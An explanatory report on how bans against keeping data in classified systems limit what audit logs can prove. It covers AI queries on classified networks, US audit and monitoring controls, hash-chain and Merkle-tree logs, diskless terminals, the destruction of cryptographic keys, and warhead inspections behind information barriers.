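# Classified systems that forbid keeping data, and tamper-evident logs of AI

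## What a ban on keeping data means, and what a tamper-evident log needs

Some security regimes forbid storing certain data in a given place, past a given date, or with a given party. A tamper-evident log is a record that lets a checker detect whether entries were later altered, deleted or reordered. Investigators use such logs to establish what happened on a computer system, so the logs have to last. A ban on keeping data therefore limits what anyone can later prove. This now matters for AI because governments run language models on classified networks and may one day have to show how their staff used them.

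### One query and the data it creates

An analyst on a Secret network might ask a language model to summarize last week's reports on a foreign port and name the ships in them. Those reports aren't in the model's training data, so the software around it searches a document store, pastes the results into the model's input, and perhaps calls a second tool to look up ship names. A safety filter checks the prompt and the answer against the rules for using the system before any text appears on the screen.

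*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) traces this kind of sequence in open-source AI agents, which are programs where a model runs tools in a loop to reach a goal. The software keeps a message list that begins with its standing instructions and the user's request. It adds each model output and tool result to the end, and the model then processes the whole list again. By the end, the list holds the user's messages, the tool calls and their results, the model's intermediate reasoning, and the final answer, which may be all the user sees. A classified deployment will differ in its details, but it creates much the same data.

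| Data | Where it could come to rest |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Browser cache on the terminal; conversation history on a server |
| Retrieved documents | The original store; a search cache; the copy pasted into the message list |
| Tool calls and results | The agent's transcript; the separate log of each tool |
| Output | Conversation history; any report or email the analyst pastes it into |
| Safety-filter verdicts | The filter's own log, sometimes with the suspect text attached |
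| User identity | The login server; every log that carries a user identifier |
| Time | All of the above |

Whether any of this lasts depends first on hardware. Volatile memory, such as a computer's main memory or the memory on a graphics processor, loses its contents when the power goes off, while non-volatile memory, such as a disk or a flash drive, keeps them. Pirch and colleagues make the same distinction for agents, comparing the message list to temporary memory and files to persistent storage.

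Data often persists without anyone having chosen to keep it. Persistence here means that data remains on storage after the session, measurement or legal period for which someone allowed it. Operating systems move idle memory onto disk when memory runs short. A crashing program may dump its memory into a file, and some model servers save their working state for a long prompt to disk to avoid computing it twice.

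### Boundaries, spillage and four kinds of ban

The US government classifies information by the harm a leak could do. Under Executive Order 13526 of 2009, a leak of Confidential information could damage national security, a leak of Secret information could damage it seriously, and a leak of Top Secret information could do "exceptionally grave damage". Officials approve each computer system to hold information up to a set level. The security boundary is the edge of the approved system.

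Spillage occurs when classified data land on a system that isn't approved to hold them. If the analyst's Secret prompt ends up in a log on an unclassified server, that is spillage, even if no outsider ever reads the log. The government has separate rules for cleaning it up. CSIAC's *DoW Cybersecurity Policy Chart* (2025), a guide to current policy from a Pentagon information center, lists a national policy and a national instruction on spillage. ODNI's *Insider Threat Overlays* (2018), from the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, dates the instruction to February 2008.

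The discussion so far covers where secrets may go. Bans on keeping data are more specific and come in four kinds.

- By place: some hardware may not store the data, though other hardware may. A diskless terminal displays Secret files from a server and keeps none of them.
- By time: whoever holds the data must delete them after a set period. A US surveillance court gave the National Security Agency (NSA) five years to hold bulk phone records.
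- By legal authority: the data may exist only while a valid legal basis covers them. Police in the European Union who run certain face-recognition searches, and then fail to get authorization, must delete the results.
- By party: one party may keep the data and another may not. An inspector may learn that a warhead is genuine without taking home the measurements.

An auditor should ask which kind of ban applies before concluding that the evidence is gone. A ban by place may only move the data to another room. A ban by party leaves the data with someone else. For example, an AI company's agreement might keep it from seeing any prompts on a classified network while the agency that typed them stores every one. Bans by time and by legal authority are stricter because they can apply to every copy.

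### What US rules require classified systems to record

It is tempting to suppose that secret systems keep few records. The published US rules require a great many.

*Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), usually called SP 800-53, is a catalog of safeguards, or controls, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Each control has blanks for an organization to fill in. *Audit and Accountability (AU)*, from FedRAMP, the government's program for approving cloud services, reproduces the controls on logging. One of them, AU-3, requires each audit record to establish what type of event occurred, when and where it occurred, its source, its outcome, and who or what was involved.

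A record can satisfy AU-3 without containing any of what the user typed. NIST's accompanying guidance, which STIGViewer's *Content of Audit Records* reprints, gives time stamps, network addresses, user identifiers and filenames as typical entries. A record limited to such entries is a metadata-only record, which shows who did what, when and with which system, but not the content.

For classified and other national security systems, the Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS), an interagency body, sets details that NIST's catalog leaves open and adds requirements. It rates each system low, moderate or high according to the harm that would follow from a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, and assigns controls to match. CNSS's *Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (2022) calls for logging on all information systems and network components,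 and for a review of the records at least weekly. It also adds session audit (AU-14), a control that goes beyond metadata by letting designated people record or watch the content of a user's session in defined circumstances. CNSS applies this control at every level of confidentiality and integrity, citing insider threats. FedRAMP includes it in none of its baselines for cloud services.

The requirements for protecting the log are more uneven. CNSS requires every system to guard audit information against unauthorized access, modification and deletion. Only systems with a high integrity rating must also protect the log's integrity cryptographically and have two people authorize certain operations on audit records. The catalog includes write-once hardware, which cannot overwrite entries, but none of the CNSS baselines do. A classified system can therefore comply with the baseline and still rely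 mostly on access controls and honest administrators to keep its log trustworthy.

Audit logs also have expiry dates. CNSS leaves the retention period to the National Archives' General Records Schedules, which set how long agencies keep common types of record.

A second body of rules concerns watching people. NITTF's *How CNSSD 504 Defines UAM* (2017), a bulletin from the National Insider Threat Task Force, explains the directive on user activity monitoring that CNSS issued in 2014. Every executive-branch agency should have five minimum capabilities:

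- keystroke monitoring;
- capture of full application content, such as email, chat, and data import and export;
- screen capture;
- file shadowing, which tracks documents after someone renames or moves them;
- attribution of all collected data to a specific user.

Keystroke monitoring would capture the analyst's prompt and screen capture would capture the answer, so a monitoring archive may well hold the content of a query even if the AI software stores nothing. But NITTF describes collection at the level of the device, which could miss documents that the software retrieved but never displayed, tool calls between servers, and the filter's verdict. Keystroke monitoring would also record nothing from an agent working overnight, because the agent presses no keys.

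The Pentagon's own instruction on insider threats (DoD, 2024) is broader still. It makes the department's chief information officer responsible for audit and monitoring standards on both classified and unclassified networks, and for guiding the department's components in collecting, storing and sharing "any data generated by any user of any DoD network". An earlier commentary, Federal News Network's *How monitoring user activity on unclassified networks can help protect classified networks*, had criticized the lack of a comparable directive for unclassified government networks, which meant that classified networks had been subject to more recording.

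A system that can record may not do so, and AU-14 in particular operates only in circumstances that each organization defines. The first assumption behind the CNSS baselines is that information in these systems is "relatively persistent". Where it isn't, as on a diskless terminal, officials have to adjust the controls. The baselines also leave the special needs of classified information to a separate supplement, the classified overlay.

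Several of these documents have changed editions, so it is easy to quote an outdated one. NIST's catalog is still at Revision 5, with a minor release, 5.2.0, from August 2025; FedRAMP's copy of that release was last modified on May 11, 2026. The CNSS baselines date from July 2022, and CSIAC's *Changelog for the DoD Cybersecurity Policy Chart*, with entries up to August 3, 2026, lists no replacement for them. The changelog dates the classified overlay to September 2022 and lists a new edition of the CNSS audit instruction, which the baselines refer to for the events a system must log, in December 2024. CNSS also reissued its insider-threat directive in September 2021, so NITTF's five capabilities show the minimum as it stood in 2014. NIST has planned voluntary sets of controls for different uses of AI.

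People who copy, extract or summarize classified information must carry its classification forward, so an audit record takes on the classification of its content. A keystroke log of a Secret prompt, for example, is itself Secret, so it must stay inside a boundary approved for Secret data, and an auditor without clearance cannot read it. Even a filename can be classified. Monitoring records are also sensitive because of what they reveal about employees. NITTF's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024) warns that they can be "career-damaging or highly embarrassing" and says staff who handle them should be trained in retention and privacy law. Agencies therefore have good reason to hold such material in a controlled enclave, a separately secured store that only named overseers or technicians may open.

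### How a log reveals tampering

Access rules keep most people away from a log. They do little against the administrator who runs it. Cryptography offers a different kind of protection, and three entries are enough to show how it works:

- e₁: 09:14:02, user A17 submits a prompt.
- e₂: 09:14:05, the system retrieves six documents for A17.
- e₃: 09:14:21, the filter allows the output.

The basic tool is a hash, a short fixed-length fingerprint of data. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns an input of practically any length into 256 bits. The same input always gives the same hash, and changing one letter gives a completely different hash. Finding two inputs with the same hash should be infeasible.

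In a hash chain, each hash covers the current entry together with the hash before it. Writing H for the hash function and ‖ for joining two pieces of data:

h₁ = H(e₁)
h₂ = H(h₁ ‖ e₂)
h₃ = H(h₂ ‖ e₃)

If an administrator later changes "six documents" to "two" in entry e₂, h₂ changes. Because h₃ is computed from h₂, it changes too, even though nobody touched e₃. An auditor who holds the original h₃ recalculates the chain and finds a mismatch. Deleting e₂ or swapping it with e₃ also produces a mismatch.

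An administrator who can edit e₂ can probably also recalculate h₂ and h₃ and save them over the old values, which leaves the altered log consistent with itself. A witness, meaning an outside party, can expose the change if it received h₃ beforehand and kept it. The witness needs only those 32 bytes and never has to read the log. But if the administrator rewrites e₂ before sending h₃, the witness will keep the hash of a false record. On a classified network, either the witness must sit inside the boundary or somebody must approve sending hashes out.

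A chain is clumsy when the auditor may see only one entry. To check e₂ against h₃, the auditor needs h₁ and every entry after e₂. A Merkle tree solves this by hashing the entries separately and then hashing the hashes together in pairs:

L₁ = H(e₁), L₂ = H(e₂), L₃ = H(e₃)
N = H(L₁ ‖ L₂)
R = H(N ‖ L₃)

The top value, R, is the root, and it depends on every entry beneath it. To prove that e₂ is in the log, the log's keeper gives the auditor e₂, L₁ and L₃. The auditor calculates L₂, then N, then R, and compares the result with the witness's copy of R. If the administrator had changed six documents to two in e₂, then L₂, N and R would all be different. The auditor never sees the text of e₁ or e₃. Even in a log of a million entries, a proof for one entry takes only about 20 hashes.

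L₁ and L₃ might reveal information, because hashes conceal long, unpredictable text well but short, predictable text badly. If a log stored only the hash of "allowed" or "blocked", anyone could hash both words and see which one matched. A nine-digit identity number has a billion possible values, and a single graphics card can try them all in about a second.

The remedy is a salt, a string of random bits mixed in before hashing. With salt s and content m, the log stores

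c = H(s ‖ m)

The value c is a commitment to m. The keeper can later reveal s and m for anyone to check, but cannot produce a different text that fits c. Nobody without the salt can find m by guessing. A log entry can therefore hold a commitment to the analyst's prompt while the prompt itself stays in a controlled enclave. The chain or tree is computed over the commitment, so it stays valid even if somebody destroys the text. This makes it possible to build logs from which entries can be deleted. One can show mathematically how little a commitment to a Secret prompt reveals, but an official has to decide whether it may leave a Secret system.

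### What an auditor wants from the record

An auditor needs a log to have four properties. Integrity means the entries have not changed since the system wrote them. Completeness means the log contains every event that belongs in it. Readability means the auditor can access and understand the content, which requires clearance, any necessary keys, and text that still exists. Attribution ties each entry to the person or process responsible.

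*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) shows why attribution is harder with AI. A person may delegate a task to a planning agent, which delegates to a second agent, which calls a tool. Existing authorization systems typically keep only the latest member of this chain, so a log built on them could name a piece of software instead of the person who delegated the task. Tallam's design keeps the whole chain and produces a tamper-evident record of every decision. Tamper detection worked as intended in tests of the design's core software. The design covers agents' actions but not the text that models write.

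A ban on keeping content threatens readability most directly. Suppose the analyst's prompt, documents and answer are all gone, and only the three entries remain, with commitments in place of the text. An auditor can still establish that A17 used the model at 09:14, that the system retrieved six documents, and that the filter flagged nothing. But nobody can tell what A17 asked, whether the model invented a ship, or whether the filter should have flagged something. The auditor cannot rerun the query without the prompt. Even with the prompt, the answer may differ, because the model picks its words partly at random and the document store has since changed.

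A tamper-evident log can still be incomplete, because no hash can reveal an event that the system never logged. CNSS requires near-real-time alerts when logging fails, but its baselines leave out the control that would shut the system down, so work can continue without a record. A deletion rule makes such gaps harder to interpret, because missing content may have been deleted to follow the rule or to hide something. The auditor can tell which only if someone recorded who deleted the content, when, and under what authority.

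A log can preserve integrity and attribution under a ban on keeping content, as long as the ban allows it to keep hashes and metadata. Some bans cover metadata too. The NSA's phone records, for example, contained numbers, times and durations but no conversations, and the NSA had to delete that metadata.

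## Diskless terminals and cryptographic keys

A rule against keeping data in a particular place, such as on a diskless terminal, leaves both the files and the log on a server. The rule for cryptographic keys is stricter, because their holders must destroy them soon after they expire and keep only a ledger that identifies each key without giving its value.

### The missing disks at Los Alamos

In July 2004 Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, which designs nuclear weapons for the US government, took an inventory and found two disks missing. According to the Department of Energy press release *Energy Secretary Abraham Directs McSlarrow to Take Personal Charge of Security Inquiry* (2004), the disks contained classified data and had been lost in the Weapons Physics Directorate. A search and another inventory had not located them. Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham blamed "widespread disregard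 of security procedures" by the staff.

Route Fifty's *Los Alamos security breach prompts crackdown* (2004) mentions earlier incidents at the laboratory in December 2003 and May 2004, which a laboratory spokesman considered less serious. The problem was what the department called classified removable electronic media (CREM), meaning storage that holds secrets and that a person can carry out of the room. The laboratory's director, Peter Nanos, told employees that "if you can't keep track of classified materials, you can't work here", and work there almost stopped.

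Associated Press' *Critical Los Alamos Security Report Released* (2005) says the department's own review concluded that the two disks had never existed and that somebody had only recorded bar codes for them. A separate FBI investigation reached the same conclusion. The department still called the weaknesses severe, and its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which oversees the weapons laboratories, cut the University of California's fee for managing Los Alamos by $5.8 million, according to the news site SpaceWar.

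A tamper-evident log would not have prevented any of this. It would have preserved the two false entries unaltered. Showing that they were false took a physical search and two investigations.

The department dealt with the problem of removable media by buying diskless computers, which had no media to remove. According to a 2009 case study by GTSI, a contractor on the project, removable media had been a persistent problem for NNSA. After a federal mandate for stronger cybersecurity, the department's chief information officer and NNSA proposed evaluating commercial diskless machines. GTSI does not single out the 2004 affair as the cause, and three incidents in about seven months were reason enough without it. After a pilot, NNSA put the design into production and extended it to other sites, with authority to run it in classified environments.

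### A session on a diskless terminal

A diskless terminal, or thin client, is a computer with no storage that its user can write to.

1. **Boot.** The terminal has no disk to start from, so its built-in firmware contacts a server over the network. It loads what it needs into memory, or starts a small fixed program that can do little except display a screen.
2. **Login.** The user presents credentials, and the server checks them and opens a session. The server can write its first log entry at this point.
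3. **Work.** Keystrokes and mouse movements travel to the server. The server runs the programs, opens the files, and sends back pictures of the screen.
4. **Logout.** The server saves the user's data to its own storage. In NNSA's system this happened automatically.
5. **Power-off.** The terminal's memory loses its contents. This takes seconds to minutes, and longer if the chips are cold, so a thief who moves very fast might recover something.

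"Diskless" covers more than one design, and the design affects what can be audited. GTSI's suppliers included Citrix, best known for software that keeps the processing on a server and sends only the display, and Ardence, whose software streamed a whole operating system over the network to a desktop machine. With streaming, the desktop does the processing and documents pass through its memory, so a server can't record some events unless the desktop reports them. Remote display gives a better log because the server carries out every action and can record it immediately.

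If the analyst who asked a language model about a foreign port had used a remote-display terminal, the terminal would hold no record of the query. The browser runs in the data center, so its cache is stored there, along with the conversation history and the retrieved documents. An investigator loses no evidence and has fewer machines to search, and the user cannot take the disks home or reformat them.

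The arrangement works only if every other way of removing data is closed. NNSA's terminals had their USB ports disabled in firmware. The need for this soon became obvious, when a contract worker took classified material home from Los Alamos in 2006, some of it on a flash drive. Friedman, the department's inspector general, examined the case in *Selected Controls over Classified Information at the Los Alamos National Laboratory* and found that the laboratory had left open computer ports through which data could leave secure systems. Even with every port closed, a user can photograph the screen without the terminal or the server recording it.

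GTSI also lists "tamper-proof auditing" among NNSA's requirements but doesn't describe a mechanism. Moving the log to a server keeps the person at the terminal from accessing it, but the server's administrator can, so an outside witness is still needed.

### Phones and laptops that reach classified networks

The NSA has a separate set of rules for laptops used in places like hotels, where they lack the physical protection a guarded building gives a terminal.

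The agency's Commercial Solutions for Classified program lets government customers connect to classified networks with commercial products combined in approved ways. NSA's *Capability Packages* lists the current designs. Version 2.8.0 of the Mobile Access Capability Package, dated March 27, 2026, replaced version 2.7.1. A device under this package encrypts its traffic twice, in an inner and an outer tunnel, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the data.

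The change NSA names in the new version is the addition of quantum-resistant encryption as an "objective" requirement, which in this program means a preferred option that is not yet compulsory. Editions of the package have offered agencies three choices for storage.

| Type of device | What may remain on it | Handling when switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Thin | Private keys, certificates and settings, but no classified data | Need not count as classified, as long as none of its keys is classified |
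| Encrypted storage | Classified data, under encryption that NSA has approved for data at rest | Need not count as classified |
| Classified | Classified data, under the device's built-in encryption | Counts as classified at all times |

An agency can make a device thin by giving it only a remote desktop, by confining the user to a virtual machine that resets itself, or by configuring the operating system to block local saving. Whichever method it chooses, the agency must keep the device under continuous physical control. The user must also obey a rule against saving classified data, in case the technology fails to prevent it.

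There is no general ban on storing classified data on a mobile device. DISA, the Pentagon's information-technology agency, offers a "Data-at-Rest" Windows laptop for Secret work (*DOD Mobility Classified Capability NextGen Device*), and the name suggests the encrypted-storage option. NSA has a separate package for stored data, and its March 2026 edition adds a design that protects the whole disk with two layers of software encryption. An investigator who recovers a device needs to know which option the agency chose, because a thin laptop should contain no documents, while an encrypted one may contain thousands.

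Even a thin device stores its private keys when the power is off, because it needs them to prove its identity to the network. The device's own encryption protects them. If someone loses the device, administrators can revoke the keys' certificates, and the network will then refuse the connection.

Most of the logging happens at the gateways at the other end of the tunnels. Earlier editions required the gateways to record when each tunnel opened and closed, all login attempts, attempts at forbidden actions, all administrator actions, the loading and revocation of certificates, clock changes, and any operation on the log itself, including deletion. Each entry had to include much the same details as AU-3 requires. Auditors also had to watch for one device's certificate being used from two network addresses at once, a sign that somebody had copied its keys.

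The program now has a separate annex on continuous monitoring, which covers the packages for mobile devices, wireless networks and links between sites. Its second edition added rules for virtual devices and clarified how often someone must review the data. It also lets an agency use mobile device management, the server software that configures a fleet of phones and laptops, instead of monitoring each device directly. One collector typically sits in the zone between the outer and inner tunnels, and another sits inside the classified network. Gateway logs can show that a device connected at 09:10 and moved 40 megabytes, but the contents are visible only on the servers inside the network.

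Outsiders can only partly check these rules. NSA publishes the packages and maps the mobile one to the CNSS controls, but its risk assessment for each package is classified.

### Non-persistence in the NIST catalog

NIST's catalog of safeguards includes a control called non-persistence (SI-14). Under this control, an organization chooses which components and services to start in a known state and shut down at the end of each session or at intervals it sets.

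The purpose is to defend against intruders, who often break in quietly and stay for months. If a virtual desktop disappears every evening and a clean copy replaces it every morning, an intruder has to break in again each day. Under an optional extension, the organization creates or refreshes information when needed and deletes it afterwards, because old data attract thieves and help them find their way around a network. Another extension requires the clean copy to come from a trusted source, since restoring an infected image would preserve the infection.

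SI-14 is compatible with the audit controls in the same catalog, which require organizations to create and retain records, because logs can be kept on a different machine from the one that generates them. An organization can delete the desktop every evening and still keep its log for years. An extension of AU-4, the control on log storage, has the organization transfer logs to another system at a frequency it sets, and NIST's guidance treats the original storage as temporary. An extension of AU-9, the control on protecting audit information, requires a repository on physically different equipment.

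This works only if somebody fills in the blanks in the controls consistently. FedRAMP, for example, requires records to be copied to separate equipment at least once a week. That might suit a permanent server, but a desktop that resets every evening and is copied on Fridays would lose four days of records before the first copy, even though each control would look satisfied on its own. An organization that uses SI-14 has to copy the log before every reset, or preferably continuously. NIST includes SI-14 in none of its standard baselines, so organizations that adopt it have to notice the conflict themselves.

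Apple applies the same idea to servers in Private Cloud Compute, its service for running AI models.

### When a device fails before sending its log

Suppose a laptop sends its log to the server at the start of every minute. At 09:14:10 the user opens a forbidden file, and at 09:14:40 the battery dies. The server has entries up to 09:14:00. If the laptop kept its unsent entries only in memory, the entry recording that the file was opened is lost.

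If a device produces r events per second and uploads them every T seconds, a failure destroys at most r × T events, and half that on average if it happens at a random time. At two events per second and one upload per minute, the average loss is 60 events and the worst case is 120. A dishonest user who knows the schedule can cause a loss close to the worst case by acting just after one upload and cutting the power just before the next.

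Hash chains don't solve this, because a chain with its last links missing is still valid. The chain that reached the server ends at 09:14:00 and passes verification. Numbering the entries helps only if the device reconnects. If entry 51 then arrives after entry 48, the server can detect that two are missing. A regular signal from the device, say every five seconds, would show roughly when it went silent, but an auditor still couldn't tell whether the cause was a flat battery, a dropped connection or a deliberate shutdown.

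One remedy is to let the device keep its unsent log on storage that survives a power cut. Many phones already have such a log. NSA's packages call for products validated in the US under Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products. Since 2015, the scheme has required mobile devices to generate audit records and protect them in storage. It also requires new records to overwrite the oldest when space runs out, so a phone that stays offline long enough will erase the start of its unsent log. Keeping a log on the device also partly undoes the ban on keeping data, because the filenames and search terms it records can themselves be classified.

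The other remedy is for the server to record each request and confirm that the entry is safe before it opens the file. Remote display makes this fairly simple because the server already performs every action. The drawback is that work stops when the log or the network fails, which the CNSS baselines do not require.

### Why old keys are the most dangerous

A cryptographic key is a secret value used to turn a readable message into an unreadable one and back. In the military systems that shaped the rules on keys, everyone on a radio network shares the same key and changes it on a schedule, often daily. When a new key takes effect, the old one is called superseded. The network no longer uses it, but anyone who has it can still decrypt messages recorded while it was in effect.

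A superseded key is the most sensitive kind. An enemy can record encrypted radio traffic for years without being able to read it. If the enemy then obtains a superseded key, it can read every recorded message that key protected. A key for next month has protected nothing yet, and its owners can replace it if they notice the loss. US military instructions for a ship or station in danger of capture therefore require superseded keys to be destroyed first, current keys next, and reserve keys last.

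In normal times, a deadline for destroying old keys also limits how much a capture can expose. Older Navy rules gave holders 12 hours to destroy key material marked "CRYPTO" after it was superseded. Older Army rules called for destruction immediately after use, or within 72 hours where that wasn't possible. If each key lasts for a period P and its holder destroys it within a time D after it expires, a captor can read messages going back at most P + D. With daily keys, that is 36 hours under the Navy's rule and 96 hours under the Army's limit. A station that kept its old keys until the end of the month could expose the entire month's messages.

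An enemy can still record encrypted messages now and decrypt them later, once it has a quantum computer able to break today's codes. This is the main reason to adopt quantum-resistant encryption before such a computer exists. One of the program's annexes, updated in March 2026, lets customers add secret keys that both ends share in advance, because these resist quantum attack. Shared keys need careful bookkeeping, so the old methods of accounting for them are still useful.

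### Accounting for a key without recording it

The U.S. Navy's *EKMS-1E* (2017) sets policy for managing electronic and physical cryptographic keys in the Navy, Marine Corps, Coast Guard and Military Sealift Command. It warns that people who depart from the procedures could be prosecuted under the espionage laws.

The ledger identifies each item by three labels. The short title is a code for the kind of item, the edition identifies the issue, and the serial or accounting number identifies the individual copy. In an invented example, short title KT-104, edition F, copy 57 is a canister of paper tape with one segment for each day of June. When the canister arrives, the custodian signs for it. At every change of watch, the incoming supervisor and a witness count the material together and both sign the inventory. They report any discrepancy to the custodian.

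On June 15, after the key for June 14 has expired, two people burn that segment, or shred or pulverize it beyond recognition. They enter the date beside segment 14 on the destruction report and both sign. The U.S. Air Force's 1997 rules, *Communications Security (COMSEC)*, also have sections on witnesses and destruction records, and they apply two-person integrity to Top Secret keys, which means that no one is ever alone with the material.

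The ledger works well even though it records only metadata about each key, never the key's value. If messages from June 14 leak in August, an investigator can find out which stations held that day's key, who had custody of copy 57, whether they destroyed it on time, and who witnessed the destruction. If the ledger included the key's value, it would be another copy of the secret and would also have to be destroyed.

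Only seals, printing and the honesty of the people handling it connect the label "KT-104, edition F, copy 57, segment 14" to a particular strip of paper, whereas a cryptographic commitment is mathematically tied to its data. If somebody burned a blank strip and kept the real one, the ledger would look the same. The keepers could safely add a hash of each key, because a long random key is impossible to guess by trial, but they would still need a witness to confirm that the burned strip matched the hash.

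### Zeroization

Zeroization means erasing cryptographic keys from a device by overwriting or otherwise altering the memory that holds them, so that nobody can recover them. The name comes from writing zeros over the old values. An operator can trigger it with a switch or a command, software can do it when a key expires, and some devices do it when a sensor detects that someone has opened the case.

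How a device erases a key depends on the memory that holds it. In volatile memory, the device overwrites the key and cuts the power. Flash memory is harder to erase because the chip spreads its writes around to avoid wearing out any one spot, so an attempt to overwrite the key may write elsewhere and leave the original in place. Designers therefore often store keys only in encrypted form, under a master key held in a small memory that the device can reliably erase. Erasing the master key makes the encrypted keys unusable.

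The great advantage of zeroizing is speed. A crew facing capture can zeroize a radio in a moment, whereas burning a safe full of paper takes much longer. The record is worse, though, because nobody stops to find a witness and fill in a form. Afterwards, the crew reconstructs which keys were in which device from memory and the ledger of what they had loaded. A device can log its own zeroization without revealing the key, but if the enemy captures the device, the crew loses the log too.

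Checking that a key has been erased is also difficult. An officer can try to use the key, and if the attempt fails, that shows the working copy is gone. But another copy may remain elsewhere on the chip, in a backup, or in the separate device that loaded the key.

### Witnesses who sign falsely

Two signatures protect against one dishonest or careless person. They don't protect against two people who agree to lie, and they do little to stop a tired colleague from signing for a burning without having seen it, which produces a report identical to an honest one.

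Such a lie is discovered mainly if the key reappears. The U.S. Air Force requires units to report any use of a superseded key as an incident, so a transmission that uses one should prompt an inquiry. But an enemy decrypting old recordings transmits nothing, and can use the key every day without the ledger's keepers knowing.

An honest destruction report does not show that no copy exists. John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, sold key lists to the Soviet Union from the late 1960s and ran a spy ring until his arrest in 1985. He photographed the lists, so the originals could go back into the safe, pass every inventory, and be burned on schedule in front of truthful witnesses. Sealed canisters that release one segment at a time make this kind of copying harder because they keep future keys out of sight. Electronic distribution goes further, since a key can pass from one device to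 another without anyone seeing it, but then a witness to the key's destruction can see only an on-screen message that it is gone.

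## Warhead inspections that keep no measurements

Inspectors who check another country's nuclear warheads would see a red or green light, and the equipment would erase the measurement behind it. They would have little more evidence than someone who witnesses the destruction of an electronic key. Only the inspectors are barred from learning how the weapon is built, since the host country already knows. Engineers have mostly met this restriction by making sure that nobody keeps the data.

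### Why the measurement is secret

Plutonium and uranium give off gamma rays and neutrons. A gamma-ray detector sorts the rays by energy into a spectrum, in which each isotope (a variety of an element with its own atomic mass) produces its own peaks. Neutron counts help show how much plutonium is present. Together the readings can reveal what materials a warhead contains and, to some extent, how they are arranged. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, give the ratio of explosive yield to mass as an example of information that could help another state or a non-state group build or improve a weapon.

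In the United States, knowledge about nuclear weapons is "born secret", meaning it is classified as soon as it exists. Sébastien Philippe and four colleagues stress this in a 2014 paper in INMM's *Information Analysis Technologies, Techniques and Methods for Safeguards, Nonproliferation and Arms Control*, the proceedings of a workshop on verification. They add that any hardware that processed a warhead's radiation would also be highly classified.

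For decades, arms control avoided the problem by counting missiles and bombers. New START, which expired in February 2026, did not count warheads that were in storage or retired. The two sides shared data about missiles more freely. Under the 1991 START I treaty, they exchanged almost all the telemetry from missile test flights, along with any equipment needed to play it back, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

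Inspectors under a treaty on dismantling warheads would have to know that a sealed container sent to the dismantling site held a real warhead, because the host could otherwise dismantle dummies and keep the warheads. According to Kowitt and colleagues, no state has yet tried to confirm the dismantling of warheads under an agreement with another state.

### The information barrier

In *Use of Information Barriers to Protect Classified Information* (1998), MacArthur, Johnson and colleagues at Los Alamos described the arrangement that later projects developed. An information barrier is the set of hardware, software and procedures that separates a classified measuring system from an unclassified display. The detector is on the classified side with the analyzer, the computer that interprets its signals. The inspector is on the other side with the display and a few controls.

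Anything that crosses the barrier could leak information, including the power cable, so the design calls for filtered power, shielding and suppression of radio emissions. Even an error message can leak information. Inspectors cannot bring their own radiation detectors, including the film badges that record a wearer's dose, because a badge could be used to measure the warhead.

MacArthur and colleagues set a goal of "eliminating or minimizing data retained between inspections". Ideally the system would store only unclassified data, and any classified data that had to be saved might need encryption and physical protection. They allowed for a log of activities and a record of the unclassified results. After an inspection, the files might show that container 31 passed on a certain date and who was in the room, but not what the detector measured.

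The equipment can be hard to repair once it has measured a warhead. Everything behind the barrier may stay classified after the warhead has gone, in which case the manufacturer's technicians can no longer work on it. MacArthur and colleagues wanted as many parts as possible to become unclassified again when the warhead left, though they doubted that a whole system could.

### A weapon component at Los Alamos

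In August 2000, US scientists measured a component of an American nuclear weapon at Los Alamos while a Russian delegation watched. *Review of Prior U.S. Attribute Measurement Systems* (White, 2012) describes the equipment, which had two gamma-ray detectors and a neutron counter large enough for a 30-gallon drum. Its small computers ran programs from read-only chips and held their data in volatile memory.

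After the first visitors arrived, the hosts started the system and measured the background radiation. They then tested the system in open mode on two unclassified sources, an asymmetric array of plutonium plates and 1.5 kilograms of plutonium oxide. The plates should fail a test for symmetry and the oxide a test for metal, so the visitors could check that the lights were not stuck on green.

Next the hosts switched the system to secure mode and put in the weapon component. The detectors collected data, the analyzers calculated the results, and another computer compared these with thresholds. Only yes-or-no answers reached the display. The system tested six attributes, which are properties both sides had chosen in advance, in about an hour.

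| Attribute | Published test |
|---|---|
| Plutonium is present | Several characteristic gamma-ray peaks stand out from the background by five standard deviations |
| The plutonium is weapons-grade | The ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is below 0.1 |
| There is enough of it | The mass is above 500 grams |
| It is old | Its last chemical separation was before January 1, 1997 |
| It is not an oxide | The neutron and gamma-ray signs of oxide do not both appear |
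| It is symmetrical | None of eight banks of neutron detectors differs by more than 15% from their average |

The Russians then chose the oxide for a second measurement, this time in secure mode, to see whether the answers stayed the same. Finally, the hosts showed that trying to breach the barrier would cut power to the whole system and wipe its memory.

The thresholds were as important for secrecy as the shielding. The US government had already disclosed that every American pit (the core of a weapon) with plutonium in it has at least 500 grams of it, so the Russians learned nothing new from a green light for mass. If they had been free to pick a new threshold and repeat the test, they could have narrowed the mass to about a thousandth of its possible range with ten tests.

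With a fixed test, a cheating host can also work out what to hide. The system reported oxide only if it found both signs, so a host who wanted to pass off oxide as metal needed to hide only one of them. Hosts worry most about a real warhead failing the test, while inspectors worry most about a fake passing, so MacArthur and colleagues wanted both sides to agree on acceptable error rates beforehand.

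### Certification and authentication

A system like this has to satisfy two parties who distrust each other. The host checks that it can't leak secrets, which is called certification, and the inspectors check that its lights give correct results for the object inside, which is called authentication. White points out that simple systems with an open design are easier to certify and authenticate.

Inspectors worry most about a hidden switch. *Design Guidelines for Authenticable Systems* (Geelhood, Hansen and colleagues, 2001) uses this term for hardware or software that works correctly until a secret signal makes it pass a fake. The signal could be how long someone holds down a button, or a container's bar code or weight. Ordinary tests will not find the switch unless the host happens to send the signal during one. Under earlier missile treaties, inspectors brought their own equipment, but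 for warhead inspections the host will probably supply it.

Geelhood and colleagues wanted the equipment to clear its spectrum memory before and after each measurement. Clearing it beforehand protects the inspectors from any false spectrum the host may have left there. Clearing it afterwards protects the host, but it also destroys the inspectors' best evidence. They cannot analyze the spectrum with their own software and compare the result with the light, so they have to assume that equipment that gave correct results for the test sources also gave the correct result for the warhead.

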